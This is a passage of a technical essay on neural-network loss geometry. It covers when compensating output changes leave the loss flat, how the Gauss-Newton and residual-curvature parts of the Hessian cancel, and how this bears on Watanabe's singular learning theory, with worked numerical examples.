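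The model's predictions change much faster than the loss. Watanabe measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. The divergence between the model at 0 and the model at a is half the squared distance between their centres, or about a²/2 for small a. At a = 0.1, the centre has moved to (0.1, 0.995), the divergence is 0.005 and the loss has risen by 0.00005. The ratio of the divergence to the rise in loss is therefore 100. It is 10,000 at a = 0.01 but only about 4 at a = 0.5, because the curve is by then well outside the circle of radius 1 around the origin.

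As a rises from 0 to 0.1, the loss at the point (1, 0) falls by 0.09995 and the loss at (−1, 0) rises by 0.10005. These changes average to the same 0.00005. They nearly cancel across the dataset because the loss falls at points to the right of the origin and rises at points to the left, and the data have equal numbers of each.

At a = 0, the output's first derivative is (1, 0), its second derivative is (0, −1) and the residual is (0, 1). The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian is therefore 1 and the residual-curvature part is −1. Statisticians describe a version of the gap between the Gauss-Newton part and the full Hessian as the difference between two measures of information. The Fisher information of Watanabe's model at a = 0 is 1, but the second derivative of the average loss is 0. In *The Geometry of Exponential Families*, Efron (1978) used geometry to study how well one such measure can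 substitute for the other in models that trace a curve.

### The centre of curvature

The bottleneck and Watanabe's curve both follow a rule that takes only simple plane geometry to derive. Suppose the outputs trace a curve as the weights move in some direction from a minimum of the squared error. The line from the starting outputs to the labels is then perpendicular to the curve and has length ‖r‖.

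Write κ for the curvature of the curve, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at the starting point. After moving a short distance d along its tangent, the curve has also bent by about κd²/2 toward the centre of that circle. If the labels lie on the same side, the squared distance to them is now

d² + (‖r‖ − κd²/2)² ≈ ‖r‖² + (1 − κ‖r‖)d².

Outputs moving in a straight line would give ‖r‖² + d². Bending therefore multiplies the curvature of the loss by 1 − κ‖r‖:

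vᵀHv = (1/n)‖Jv‖² (1 − κ‖r‖).

The factor is zero when ‖r‖ = 1/κ, that is, when the labels are at the centre of curvature. On Watanabe's curve, this happens at a = 0, where κ and ‖r‖ are both 1.

Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The condition number of Riemannian approximation problems*, illustrate the condition with targets above and below a parabola. Take a model with one weight w and outputs (w, w²/2), whose curvature at w = 0 is 1, and put the labels at (0, h). The loss is

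½(w² + (w²/2 − h)²) = ½h² + ½(1 − h)w² + ⅛w⁴.

With h = 0.5, the loss curves half as much as it would for a straight path. With h = 1, the labels are at the centre of curvature and the loss changes only through its w⁴ term, so moving w to 0.1 shifts the outputs by 0.1 but raises the loss by only 0.0000125. With h = 2, the starting point is a local maximum of the loss, and the loss is lowest at w = ±√2. Labels on the outer side of the bend make the loss curve more, and with h = −1 it curves twice as much as it would for a straight path.

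When outputs fill a surface of several dimensions, the curvature depends on the direction of travel. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven show that the surface has one principal curvature κ for each of its dimensions, and each contributes a factor 1 − κ‖r‖. Only bending toward the labels counts in κ. In the bottleneck example, the output vector has four entries and travels round a circle of radius 0.71, but the labels are at distance 1, so they are not at the circle's centre. The circle lies on the unit sphere around the labels as a circle of latitude lies on a globe. Its total curvature is 1.41, but the part directed toward the labels is only 1. Multiplying that part by the distance gives 1, as the rule requires.

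Placing the labels at a centre of curvature does not guarantee a minimum, however. At w = 1 the parabola passes through (1, 0.5), and its centre of curvature is (−1, 2.5). With the labels at (−1, 2.5), the loss has zero slope and zero second derivative at w = 1, but its third derivative is not zero, and the loss falls from 4 to 3.9995 when w drops to 0.9. The third derivative is zero only at the lowest point of the parabola, so only one position for the labels gives this model a minimum with zero second derivative.

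The residual r in this rule stacks the errors on all training examples into one vector, so ‖r‖ grows with the number of examples. That growth does not by itself bring a large training set closer to the condition. Including every example four times doubles ‖r‖, but it also doubles the size of the output curve, which halves κ and leaves the product κ‖r‖ unchanged.

The curvature κ of the output surface matters more. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009) reports that these surfaces bend remarkably little in nonlinear fitting problems. If κ = 0.01 at the best fit, the labels must be at a distance of 100 before the loss becomes flat.

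Labels at a centre of curvature also make the best fit very sensitive to the data. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove that a small change in the labels can move the nearest point on the surface up to 1/|1 − κ‖r‖| times as far, a factor that becomes infinite at the centre. In Watanabe's model, moving the centre of the data from (0, 0) to (0.002, 0) moves the best value of a from 0 to 0.1. In the two-input bottleneck, lengthening the first example to (1.01, 0) makes 0° the only best angle, and the network then reproduces one example almost perfectly. Changing the examples to (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) instead makes 45° the only best angle, and the network reproduces both examples badly.

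### Losses that are level between different outputs

The bottleneck and Watanabe's curve both require a nonlinear model. But some losses, unlike squared error, are constant along certain directions in output space, so even a linear model's predictions can change without changing the loss.

Absolute error gives the simplest case. Suppose the earlier model predicts f = w for two examples that have the same input but are labelled 0 and 1. For any f between 0 and 1, the errors are f and 1 − f, which sum to 1. Every prediction in the interval therefore has the same average loss of 0.5, the lowest possible, whereas squared error is minimized only at f = 0.5.

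Moving w is a compensating change because the error on one example rises by exactly as much as the error on the other falls. But where the output does not equal a label, the second derivative of absolute error with respect to the output is zero, so the Gauss-Newton term is zero even though J = 1, and nothing has to cancel. Tibshirani's uniqueness proof for linear models does not apply because absolute error is piecewise linear and therefore not strictly convex.

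Outputs can change without changing the loss even when the labels do not conflict. Take a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and two examples with inputs 1 and −1, both labelled 1. The predictions are w and −w, so the total absolute error is |w − 1| + |−w − 1|, which equals 2 for every w between −1 and 1. The model fits only the first example at w = 1 and only the second at w = −1, and in each case it predicts −1 for the other. The loss stays constant because the two errors change by equal and opposite amounts. Adding a third example with input 1 and label 1 would break this balance and make w = 1 the only best slope.

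Cross-entropy with one-hot labels is flat in a different way, because it ignores how the wrong classes share their probability. If the first of three classes is correct, the predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) both give a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.511. This equality gives a flat direction at a minimum only if something holds the first probability at 0.6 while leaving the split of the remaining 0.4 open. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by raising the 0.6 toward 1.

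If copies of the same input have conflicting labels and all three classes occur among them, the labels that stop the first predicted probability from rising also fix the other two. Suppose 60 percent of the copies belong to the first class, 30 percent to the second and 10 percent to the third. The average loss over these copies is lowest only when the network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and swapping the last two probabilities raises it from 0.898 to 1.118.

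The constraint has to come from the model, for instance from a weight that several examples share. Suppose that the training set has five examples. Three belong to the first class and two to the second, and the model has two weights, p and s, both between 0 and 1. On the three first-class examples it predicts (p, (1 − p)s, (1 − p)(1 − s)). On the other two it predicts (p, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2). The average loss is

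−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln((1 − p)/2).

The loss is smallest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.950. Raising p would lower the loss on the three first-class examples but raise it by more on the other two. The weight s does not appear in the loss. Moving s from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the prediction on the three first-class examples from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), while every example's loss stays constant throughout. The flat direction would disappear if s also affected the second-class examples, because their loss depends on how the remainder is divided.

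The loss is flat along s, but how its Hessian splits into a Gauss-Newton term and a residual-curvature term depends on what is treated as the output. If the outputs are the probabilities, both terms are zero along s, even though the probabilities change. If the outputs are raw scores equal to the logarithms of those probabilities, each example of the first class contributes 2.13 to the Gauss-Newton term at s = 0.75 and −2.13 to the residual-curvature term. The weights, predictions and loss are the same in both cases, but the Gauss-Newton term reflects the change in predictions only when the outputs are raw scores.

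## How rare exact cases are and how common approximate ones are

The two parts of the Hessian cancel exactly only when the labels take special values. Under squared error, if the labels can take any values, almost no choice of them gives a minimum with a loss-flat direction that changes the outputs. This result may not apply to class labels and word counts, which are often exactly equal across examples. Allowing a small change in loss also includes directions where the two parts nearly cancel, and a network that stops training before it reaches a minimum can have such directions without special labels.

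### Why exact flatness needs special labels

The basic argument has four premises: the loss is squared error, the outputs are smooth functions of the weights, the Jacobian J has the same rank r at every weight setting near the minimum, and the labels can take any values.

If the rank is constant, the outputs near the minimum form a smooth surface of dimension r in the nm-dimensional space of output vectors. At a minimum, the loss curvature along v then depends only on Jv, the direction in which the outputs start to move along that surface. A loss-flat direction can therefore have Jv ≠ 0 only if the labels lie at a centre of curvature of the surface. The surface's centres of curvature make up its focal set.

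*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) describes the focal set using a map that adds a point on the surface to a vector perpendicular to the surface at that point. The point takes r numbers to specify and the vector takes nm − r, so the map runs between spaces of equal dimension. A label vector is focal exactly when it is the map's value at an input where the derivative is singular, meaning that some small joint movement of the point and vector leaves their sum unchanged to first order. By Sard's theorem, explained in *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026), the values of a smooth map at its singular points have zero volume. A label vector drawn from a continuous distribution therefore has probability zero of being in the focal set.

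One of Arjevani and colleagues' examples is an ellipse, which a model with one weight w and outputs (2 cos w, sin w) traces out. Its focal set is a diamond-shaped curve with tips at (±1.5, 0) and (0, ±3). With the labels at (1.5, 0), the squared distance from outputs to labels is

0.25 + 3(1 − cos w)²,

which rises from its minimum at w = 0 only as ¾w⁴. Moving the labels to (−1.5, 0) gives the mirror image. No other point on the diamond produces a flat minimum, because the degenerate point on the ellipse is then a maximum of the distance or an inflection. Out of the whole plane, two label positions work.

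Exactly flat minima are borderline cases. Arjevani and colleagues use a classical result that the number of directions of negative curvature at a stationary point equals the number of focal points on the line from the outputs to the labels. The outputs therefore stop being a minimum once the labels move past the first focal point, as in the earlier parabola example.

Separate minima can also have the same squared error but different outputs. On the ellipse, labels at (0.75, 0) are equally far from the outputs (1, 0.87) and (1, −0.87), and every label position between (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) has two nearest outputs. That segment has zero area. *The number of singular vector tuples and uniqueness of best rank one* (2012) proves that, for any closed set, almost every point has a single nearest point in the set. So global minima with different outputs also occur only for a measure-zero set of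 labels. The proof doesn't assume smoothness or constant rank.

### Where the Jacobian loses rank

The constant-rank premise fails for many large networks. J cannot have rank nm at a minimum with nonzero residuals, so if a network has enough weights for J to have rank nm at typical settings, all its minima with nonzero loss must lie at atypical settings where the rank is lower. Arjevani and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their input to a fixed power. When the layer is wide enough, every local minimum that is not global lies where the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank.

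*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) applies Sard's theorem to the network's output map and finds that, for almost every label vector, the Jacobian J has full rank at all weight settings that fit the labels exactly. When some error remains, J can lose rank for a whole range of labels. For example, with any negative label, the model f = w² has its minimum loss at w = 0, where J is zero.

A different argument covers these points. Enclose a minimum in a small ball of weights, and let D(y) be the lowest value of half the squared error that weights in the ball can reach when the labels are y. Expanding the square gives

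½‖y‖² − D(y) = max over θ in the ball of [F(θ)·y − ½‖F(θ)‖²].

The right-hand side is a maximum of linear functions of y, so it is convex. By a theorem of Alexandrov, a convex function has a finite second derivative at almost every point. But a loss-flat direction v with Jv ≠ 0 would make this second derivative infinite. Suppose the labels shift by a small amount ε along Jv. Moving the weights by Kε along v then lowers the error by about Kε²‖Jv‖², and because v is flat, the move adds no second-order error to offset this. K can be as large as we like, so the second derivative cannot be finite.

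Countably many balls are enough to isolate every local minimum, so the exceptional labels have zero total volume even without assuming constant rank. Hebbar's guess that such cases are extremely rare was therefore right for squared error, twice-differentiable outputs and freely varying labels.

### Labels that cannot vary freely

Zero volume does not rule out exact cases when the labels come from a finite list. Class labels are vectors of zeros and ones, and the set of all such vectors also has zero volume. The bottleneck network with equally sized inputs is an exact case with such labels.

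Word counts can also produce exact cases. For example, a linear autoencoder with three hidden units might learn to reproduce five words that occur 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 times, each represented by a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The best network reproduces the two common words and uses its third unit for one direction in the space of the three rare words. Because the rare words have equal counts, that direction can point anywhere in their space, which gives two flat dimensions that change the outputs. With only two hidden units, the best network would reproduce just the two common words and would not have this freedom. Ties like this are common because most collections of text contain many words that occur exactly once.

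In an autoencoder the labels are also the inputs, so changing the labels changes the output surface too. Arjevani and colleagues handle the analogous problem by letting the data distribution vary along with the target, and show that exact cases must satisfy a polynomial equation in both. The simplest version approximates a symmetric two-by-two matrix, with entries t₀₀, t₀₁ and t₁₁, by one of rank one. With every matrix entry weighted equally, the polynomial is a power of

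(t₀₀ − t₁₁)² + 4t₀₁².

This is zero only if t₀₀ = t₁₁ and t₀₁ = 0, so the matrix must be a multiple of the identity. Such matrices form a line in a three-dimensional space, and almost any noise in the data moves the target off that line.

A symmetry in the data gives a flat direction only if it is continuous, like the rotations of the bottleneck. The ellipse has mirror symmetry, which produces two minima with equal loss but no path of constant loss between them.

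### Other losses and weight decay

Under absolute error, changing the labels may not remove ties. In the earlier line example, f(x) = wx with inputs 1 and −1, the total error for any labels a and b is |w − a| + |w + b|. This is constant for every w between a and −b, so an interval of slopes ties for best unless b = −a. The tie occurs because the inputs have equal magnitude, and changing the second input to −1.1 removes it. *Best approximation on semi-algebraic sets and k-border rank approximation of symmetric tensors* (2013) proves that ties are exceptional for some distances besides the Euclidean one, provided that polynomial equations and inequalities define the set of possible outputs. The line example meets this condition, so absolute error cannot be one of those distances.

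Cross-entropy behaves like squared error if the labels are probabilities that can vary freely. The loss on an example is a fixed function of the raw scores, minus the sum of each score times its label probability. That sum is linear in the scores, with the label probabilities as coefficients. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) gives the result that subtracting almost any linear function from a smooth function on a surface leaves no stationary point with a flat direction along the surface. This result applies once one score per example is fixed at zero, which removes the freedom to shift all the scores together without changing the loss.

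This result does not cover ordinary labels. In the earlier five-example classifier, the weight s divided the leftover probability between two wrong classes and had no effect on the loss. If the labels for the first class become (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the best value of s is 0.5, and moving it to 0.25 raises the average loss by about 0.0017. The direction is then nearly flat instead of exactly flat.

The convexity argument still works with weight decay added to the loss, because weight decay does not depend on the labels. For almost all labels, minima of the penalized loss therefore have no flat direction that changes the outputs. Where Rhee and Byun's theorem applies, it gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the error of the Gauss-Newton approximation at global minima to 31 percent. To second order, a fixed rise in the penalized loss then allows output changes at most 1.2 times as large as those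 calculated from the approximation. These results do not cover the training loss alone, because a minimum of the penalized loss is usually not a minimum of the training loss.

### Near misses within a tolerance

Nobody measures a loss to infinite precision, so near misses matter more in practice than exact cases. Give the two-input bottleneck the examples (1, 0) and (0, 0.949), whose squared lengths are 1 and 0.9. Projecting onto a line at angle t to the horizontal axis gives a total squared error of

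sin²t + 0.9 cos²t = 0.9 + 0.1 sin²t.

The total squared error is lowest only at 0°. Turning the line from there by an angle t moves the output vector by a squared distance of 1.9 sin²t. If the residual-curvature term were zero, the total squared error would rise by the same amount. It rises by only 0.1 sin²t, so the loss curvature is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 percent, of the curvature based on outputs. A fixed loss tolerance therefore allows output changes √19, or about 4.4, times larger than one would calculate from the output-based curvature.

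With a tolerance of 0.001 on the loss, the line can turn by 11.5° and the output vector can move by 0.28, whereas the output-based estimate allows only 0.06. Turning the line to 90° raises the loss by 11 percent, from 0.225 to 0.25, and the network then reproduces the example it had ignored instead of the one it had reproduced before.

More generally, if the network keeps a direction with variance a and drops one with variance b, tilting the first toward the second gives a ratio of (a − b)/(a + b). The earlier autoencoder with variances from 1 to 16 had no exactly flat direction that changed its outputs, but tilting its kept direction of variance 13 toward its dropped direction of variance 12 gives a ratio of 1/25 and output changes five times larger than expected. Of its 48 possible tilts between a kept and a dropped direction, 3 have ratios below 10 percent and 15 have ratios below 25 percent.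 Approximate cases are therefore common in this small model, even though its variances were not chosen to be nearly equal.

Larger effects require a closer coincidence. When outputs follow a curve of curvature κ, the ratio is 1 − κ‖r‖, so making the permitted output change M times larger requires κ‖r‖ to be within 1/M² of 1. For a tenfold increase, κ‖r‖ must be within 0.01 of 1.

### Large changes on a few examples

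A loss tolerance also admits rare-input changes, which involve no cancellation. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error over a million examples, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The sum of the squared errors can then rise by

2 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200.

If the network fits one example perfectly and the change affects only that example, its output can move by a distance of about 14, or a squared distance of 200. If the same total squared distance is spread evenly over a million perfectly fitted examples, each output can move by only 0.014. Under cross-entropy, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows the loss to rise by 5 on each of twenty examples. If the network had classified an example correctly with near certainty, a rise of 5 lowers the probability of the correct class to below 0.01.

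Dividing the rise in loss by half the mean squared change in the outputs separates the two effects. The ratio is 1 for the perfectly fitted example and about 0.05 for the bottleneck, where gains on one example offset losses on the other. Averaging output changes instead of the loss would therefore reveal the compensating change but not the rare-input change, because averaging either quantity over a million examples hides a large change on one of them.

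### Networks that stop before a minimum

All the rarity results concern minima, and many trained networks are not at a minimum. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels has no minimum at finite weights if the network can fit every label, so training stops while the loss can still decrease. If training with weight decay converges, it ends where the gradients of the training loss and the penalty cancel, so the gradient of the training loss is zero only if all the weights are zero.

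Where the gradient is nonzero, a weight direction v keeps the loss fixed to first order if it meets a single linear condition, ∇L·v = 0. If J has rank r, the weights can move the outputs in r independent ways, and the condition removes one of them. This leaves r − 1 independent directions that change the outputs while keeping the loss fixed to first order. At such a point, the smallest of Matveev and colleagues' digit classifiers, which has 26,506 weights, could have up to 26,505 of these directions.

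Second-order terms usually change the loss by ½t²vᵀHv after a straight step of length t in direction v, where H is the Hessian of the loss. A small correction along the gradient, also proportional to t², cancels this change. Repeating the step and correction gives a curved path on which the loss is exactly constant while the outputs change. So a network that hasn't finished training has output changes whose effects on the loss cancel exactly, without needing special labels.

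Holding the training loss fixed can still limit how far the outputs move. Suppose a model's outputs on two training examples are its two weights, both labels are zero, and training stops at (0.1, 0). The loss is a quarter of w₁² + w₂², or 0.0025, and it has the same value everywhere on the circle of radius 0.1 around the origin. Raising w₂ to 0.01 while lowering w₁ to about 0.0995 therefore keeps the loss constant. Continuing a quarter of the way around the circle moves the entire error from the first example to the second. Neither output can change by more than 0.2, the circle's diameter, without changing the loss.

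The same limit holds for any model that is linear in its weights. If two weight settings both have a loss e above the minimum, the mean squared difference between their outputs is at most 8e. A model stopped close to a minimum therefore has many directions that change its outputs, but moving along them without changing the loss can change the outputs only slightly.

Networks whose outputs are nonlinear in the weights can have more directions that preserve the loss but change the outputs, especially where the Hessian of the loss has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Combining a direction along which the loss curves up with one along which it curves down, in the right proportions, gives a direction with exactly zero curvature. The two can be added or subtracted, and if the upward-curving direction changes the outputs, at least one of these combinations does too. If both original directions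 are perpendicular to the gradient, the loss is flat to second order along the combination, with no correction needed.

Rhee and Byun prove that their low-loss points with mixed curvature exist for every label vector in a neighbourhood that does not shrink as the weight penalty goes to zero. The proof assumes that the sets of weights with equal outputs keep about the same curvature when the labels shift. Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail. In one of their examples, an arbitrarily small label shift moves all the low-loss weights to a region where the outputs are linear and the residual-curvature term is zero.

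### How large the residual-curvature term is in trained networks

Cancellation requires the residual-curvature term to be as large as the Gauss-Newton term along the same weight direction, so the measured size of the residual term gives some indication of how common compensating changes could be.

In the most recent measurements, Best McKay and colleagues trained a small network to fit a wavy function of two variables, using the fourth power of the error as the loss. At several points in training, they compared the update direction computed from the full Hessian with the one computed from the Gauss-Newton term alone. A cosine of 1 between the two would mean the residual-curvature term had no effect on the direction.

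| Optimizer that produced the weights | Cosine at a loss of 0.01 | Cosine at a loss of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Muon, which uses only gradients | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| A Gauss-Newton variant | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A cosine of 0.31 means that the two directions are 72° apart, so the term was far from negligible at the higher loss. At the lower loss it still turned the Newton update by almost 50°. That loss was a thousand times smaller, but typical errors were only about 5.6 times smaller because the loss is a fourth power of the error. Weights with the same loss also gave very different cosines depending on which optimizer had trained them.

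These numbers can't be converted into a count of flat directions. An update divides by curvature, so directions with little curvature dominate the comparison. The method also sets negative eigenvalues to zero before computing the update. The residual-curvature term can change an update's direction by adding curvature instead of removing it, as it did in half of the bottleneck's output-changing tilts.

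Granziol had earlier computed the eigenvalues of the residual-curvature term for a larger network, a VGG-16 with about 15 million weights, trained on photographs from 100 classes. Most were close to zero, and the few that were far from the rest were still smaller than the largest eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton term. Along a flat direction of unit length the two terms cancel, so the Gauss-Newton curvature cannot exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the residual-curvature term. The directions that change the outputs most are therefore unlikely to be flat. Along the many directions that change them weakly, both terms are small, and the eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine whether the terms cancel.

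Theoretical bounds don't show how common these cases are either. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* gives an upper bound on the residual-curvature term but doesn't estimate how often the term comes close to that bound or has the sign needed for cancellation.

There appears to be no direct count of the directions in a trained network that preserve loss but change outputs. Counting them would require comparing the loss curvature with the Gauss-Newton curvature in each direction, or moving the weights and recording the outputs. Until someone does this for networks of realistic size, the evidence supports only a rough ordering: exact cases at minima are rare unless the data contain ties, approximate cases are plausible wherever sizable errors remain, and first-order compensating changes exist in almost any network that has not finished training.

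## What statistical learning theory assumes about equally good solutions

Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings fit the data equally well. Its main results depend on the assumption that all weight settings with the lowest possible loss make the same predictions. This is always true if the model can reproduce the process that generated the data. If it can't, the assumption may fail, and the theory's formulas for learning then change.

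### Measuring flatness by volume

The theory treats a network as a probability model. Given an input x, a network with weights w assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each possible label y, and the loss on an example is the negative log probability of its actual label. Cross-entropy has this form, and so does squared error, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, if the network's output is the mean of a normal distribution. The theory mostly concerns the expected loss L(w), which is the average loss over new data from the same source as the training set, rather than over the training set.

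A Hessian registers flatness only to second order. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use volume instead. Take a minimum of the expected loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. In simple cases, m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

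For a single weight with loss w², the weights within a tolerance ε range from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A lower λ therefore means a more degenerate minimum.

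If the loss curves up quadratically in all d weights around a minimum, the learning coefficient λ is d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is also defined when the minima form a cross, as they do for the loss a²b². Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates that this loss has λ = 1/2, the same as a quadratic loss in one weight, and multiplicity 2.

The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on n examples to give a posterior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gave to the whole dataset. Under Watanabe's conditions it is

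nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a remainder that does not grow with n. Here w₀ is a best weight setting and Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. The λ log n term comes from volume: the posterior settles on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and these fill a share of weight space proportional to n^(−λ). Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, assume throughout that the model can represent the truth, and in that case the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n.

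The definition of λ depends only on the loss, so it counts every direction that preserves the loss, whether or not the outputs change. The bottleneck network with 80 weights had 40 flat dimensions, which gives λ = 20. Only 16 of those dimensions preserved the outputs, so measuring volume by output changes would give 32.

### Two reasons for a nonzero loss

Write q for the true distribution of the data. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

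L(w) = S + D(q‖p_w).

S is the entropy of q, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because the labels are partly random. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. A model that predicts 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, which is the coin's entropy. A model that predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693, and the extra 0.082 is KL divergence. If the weights can produce any probability, only a prediction of 0.7 minimizes the expected loss.

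If a model of a fair coin can predict only 0.3 or 0.7 as the probability of heads, its two possible predictions differ but are equally good. Each has an expected loss of 0.780, made up of 0.693 in entropy and 0.087 in divergence.

A data distribution is realizable if some weight setting reproduces it exactly. The minimum expected loss is then S, and any weights that reach it must have D = 0. These weights all give the same output distribution on every input that can occur, even when S is large. Above the minimum, weights with equal loss can still give different outputs. For example, a model that could predict any probability for the fair coin would have the same loss at 0.3 and 0.7.

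*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models used to estimate people's responses. More data removes the estimation error, but a bias remains if no model in the class can represent the true distribution. The analysis assumes that the model approaches one fixed closest distribution, but the fair-coin example has two.

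Realizability also removes the residual-curvature term from the Hessian of the expected loss at the minimum. As when a network matches labels that are themselves probabilities, the term vanishes because the predicted probabilities always sum to 1, so their second derivatives sum to 0. The Hessian then equals the Fisher information, the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ. Watanabe (2012) notes this equality in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*.

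For a classifier, the Fisher information is the Gauss-Newton term computed from the raw scores. The residuals on individual labels are not zero, but they cancel. For the fair coin, they are 0.5 and −0.5, and each occurs half the time in the same context. A direction along which the loss is flat to second order must therefore leave every predicted probability unchanged to first order, as at a perfect fit under squared error.

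### One label per context

A training set seldom contains both outcomes of the coin in the same context, because a passage of several hundred words usually occurs only once in a collection of text, followed by one particular next word. If every context in the training set is unique, the labels have no entropy given their contexts, and the whole training loss is KL divergence from the training set's label distribution to the model. Even a network that matched the process behind the text exactly would have a KL divergence above zero on its training set, so the guarantee about expected loss does not carry over to the training loss.

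Take two contexts, A and B, each followed by a fair coin toss, and suppose the training set has heads after A and tails after B. If the model gives heads the probabilities a and b, the training loss is

−½ ln(a(1 − b)).

Predicting the true probabilities, 0.5 for both A and B, gives a training loss of 0.693. Predicting 0.625 for A and 0.6 for B gives the same training loss, because 0.625 × 0.4 equals 0.5 × 0.5. The loss falls on A and rises on B by the same amount. On fresh tosses, the altered predictions have an expected loss of 0.719, compared with 0.693 for the true probabilities. Neither model minimizes the training loss if the predictions a and b can vary freely, since raising a toward 1 lowers it.

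The Hessian changes in the same way. With one label per context, the residual is either 0.5 or −0.5, and only residuals from other contexts can cancel it. At the true distribution the residuals have random signs, so in a direction where many outputs curve by similar amounts, the residual-curvature term shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 10,000 examples it would be about one percent of its size on a single example. This averaging doesn't help in directions where the outputs curve on only a few examples, and large networks have many directions. Training also fits the weights to the particular labels, so the residuals are no longer independent of the outputs' curvature.

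These difficulties fade with unlimited data, but the best solution still may not be unique. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, language models with the lowest training loss approach the set of models closest to the true source. The proof allows that set to contain more than one model. It also concerns the global optimum, which training may not reach.

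### Two conditions on the best solutions

Watanabe's theory extends beyond realizable data, but it then needs an explicit condition. Let w₀ be any weight setting with the lowest expected loss, and let

f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w)

be the rise in loss on data point x, label included, when the weights change from w₀ to w. The model has relatively finite variance if some constant c > 0 satisfies

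E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

for every w and every best w₀. The left side is the net rise in expected loss. The right side measures how much the loss changes on individual data points, whatever the sign. The condition thus rules out weight changes whose gains and losses are large and cancel almost completely.

It also rules out two different best distributions, as Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, prove in one line. If w₁ and w₂ both have the lowest loss, then

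0 = L(w₂) − L(w₁) = E[f] ≥ c E[f²],

so f is zero wherever data can occur, and the two distributions are the same. In the fair-coin example, switching the prediction from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the loss by 0.847 in one direction for heads and in the other for tails. The mean change is zero but the mean square is 0.718, so no positive c works.

Watanabe had stated a related condition, renormalizability, in 2010. It starts from the assumption that all the best weights share one distribution p₀, and requires a constant A > 0 such that

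L(w) − L(w₀) ≥ A · D(p₀‖p_w)

whenever the predictions are close to p₀. In words, the rise in loss must be at least a fixed fraction of the change in predictions. If the truth is realizable, p₀ is the truth, the two quantities are equal and A = 1.

The earlier model with outputs (w, w²/2) and labels at (0, h) shows what A measures. Treat the outputs as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, and let the data come from the same kind of distribution centred at (0, h). The KL divergence from the model at w = 0 is

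½w² + ⅛w⁴,

and the rise in loss is

½(1 − h)w² + ⅛w⁴.

When h = 0.5, the condition holds with A = 0.5. As h approaches 1, the largest possible A falls to zero. Near the minimum, A equals the factor 1 − κ‖r‖ from the centre-of-curvature rule.

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists realizability and regularity as two situations that each guarantee relatively finite variance. Regularity means there is a single best weight setting with a positive definite Hessian. A ReLU network with an active hidden unit isn't regular, because rescaling that unit produces other weights with the same outputs, so it has the guarantee only if the truth is realizable. Without either property, relatively finite variance may or may not hold.

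### How slowly Watanabe's curve learns

A single best distribution is necessary for relatively finite variance but not sufficient. In Watanabe's one-weight model, predictions move along a curve with almost no change in loss, and the only best setting is a = 0. Near that setting, E[f] is a⁴/2 and E[f²] is about a², so the ratio E[f]/E[f²] goes to zero and the variance is not relatively finite. Renormalizability also fails, because D is about a²/2.

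On n examples, moving the weight to a raises the total loss by na⁴/2 on average, while chance variation in the sample changes it by roughly √n·a in either direction. The two effects balance when a³ is about 1/√n, so a is around n^(−1/6) and the excess loss is around n^(−2/3). A thousand times more data therefore reduces the excess loss only about a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold under the usual theory, where it falls as 1/n.

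With a million examples, the sample mean typically misses the true centre by about 0.001. For a model whose predictions moved in a straight line, the fitted weight would be off by the same amount. On Watanabe's curve, the fitted weight and the predictions are both off by about 0.08.

Watanabe derives the n^(−2/3) rate for the posterior. A single weight drawn from the posterior has an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount of this order. The Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, has a lower expected loss than any single weight, by an amount of the same order. The curve bends toward the truth, so an average of several points on it lies closer to the truth than the curve itself does.

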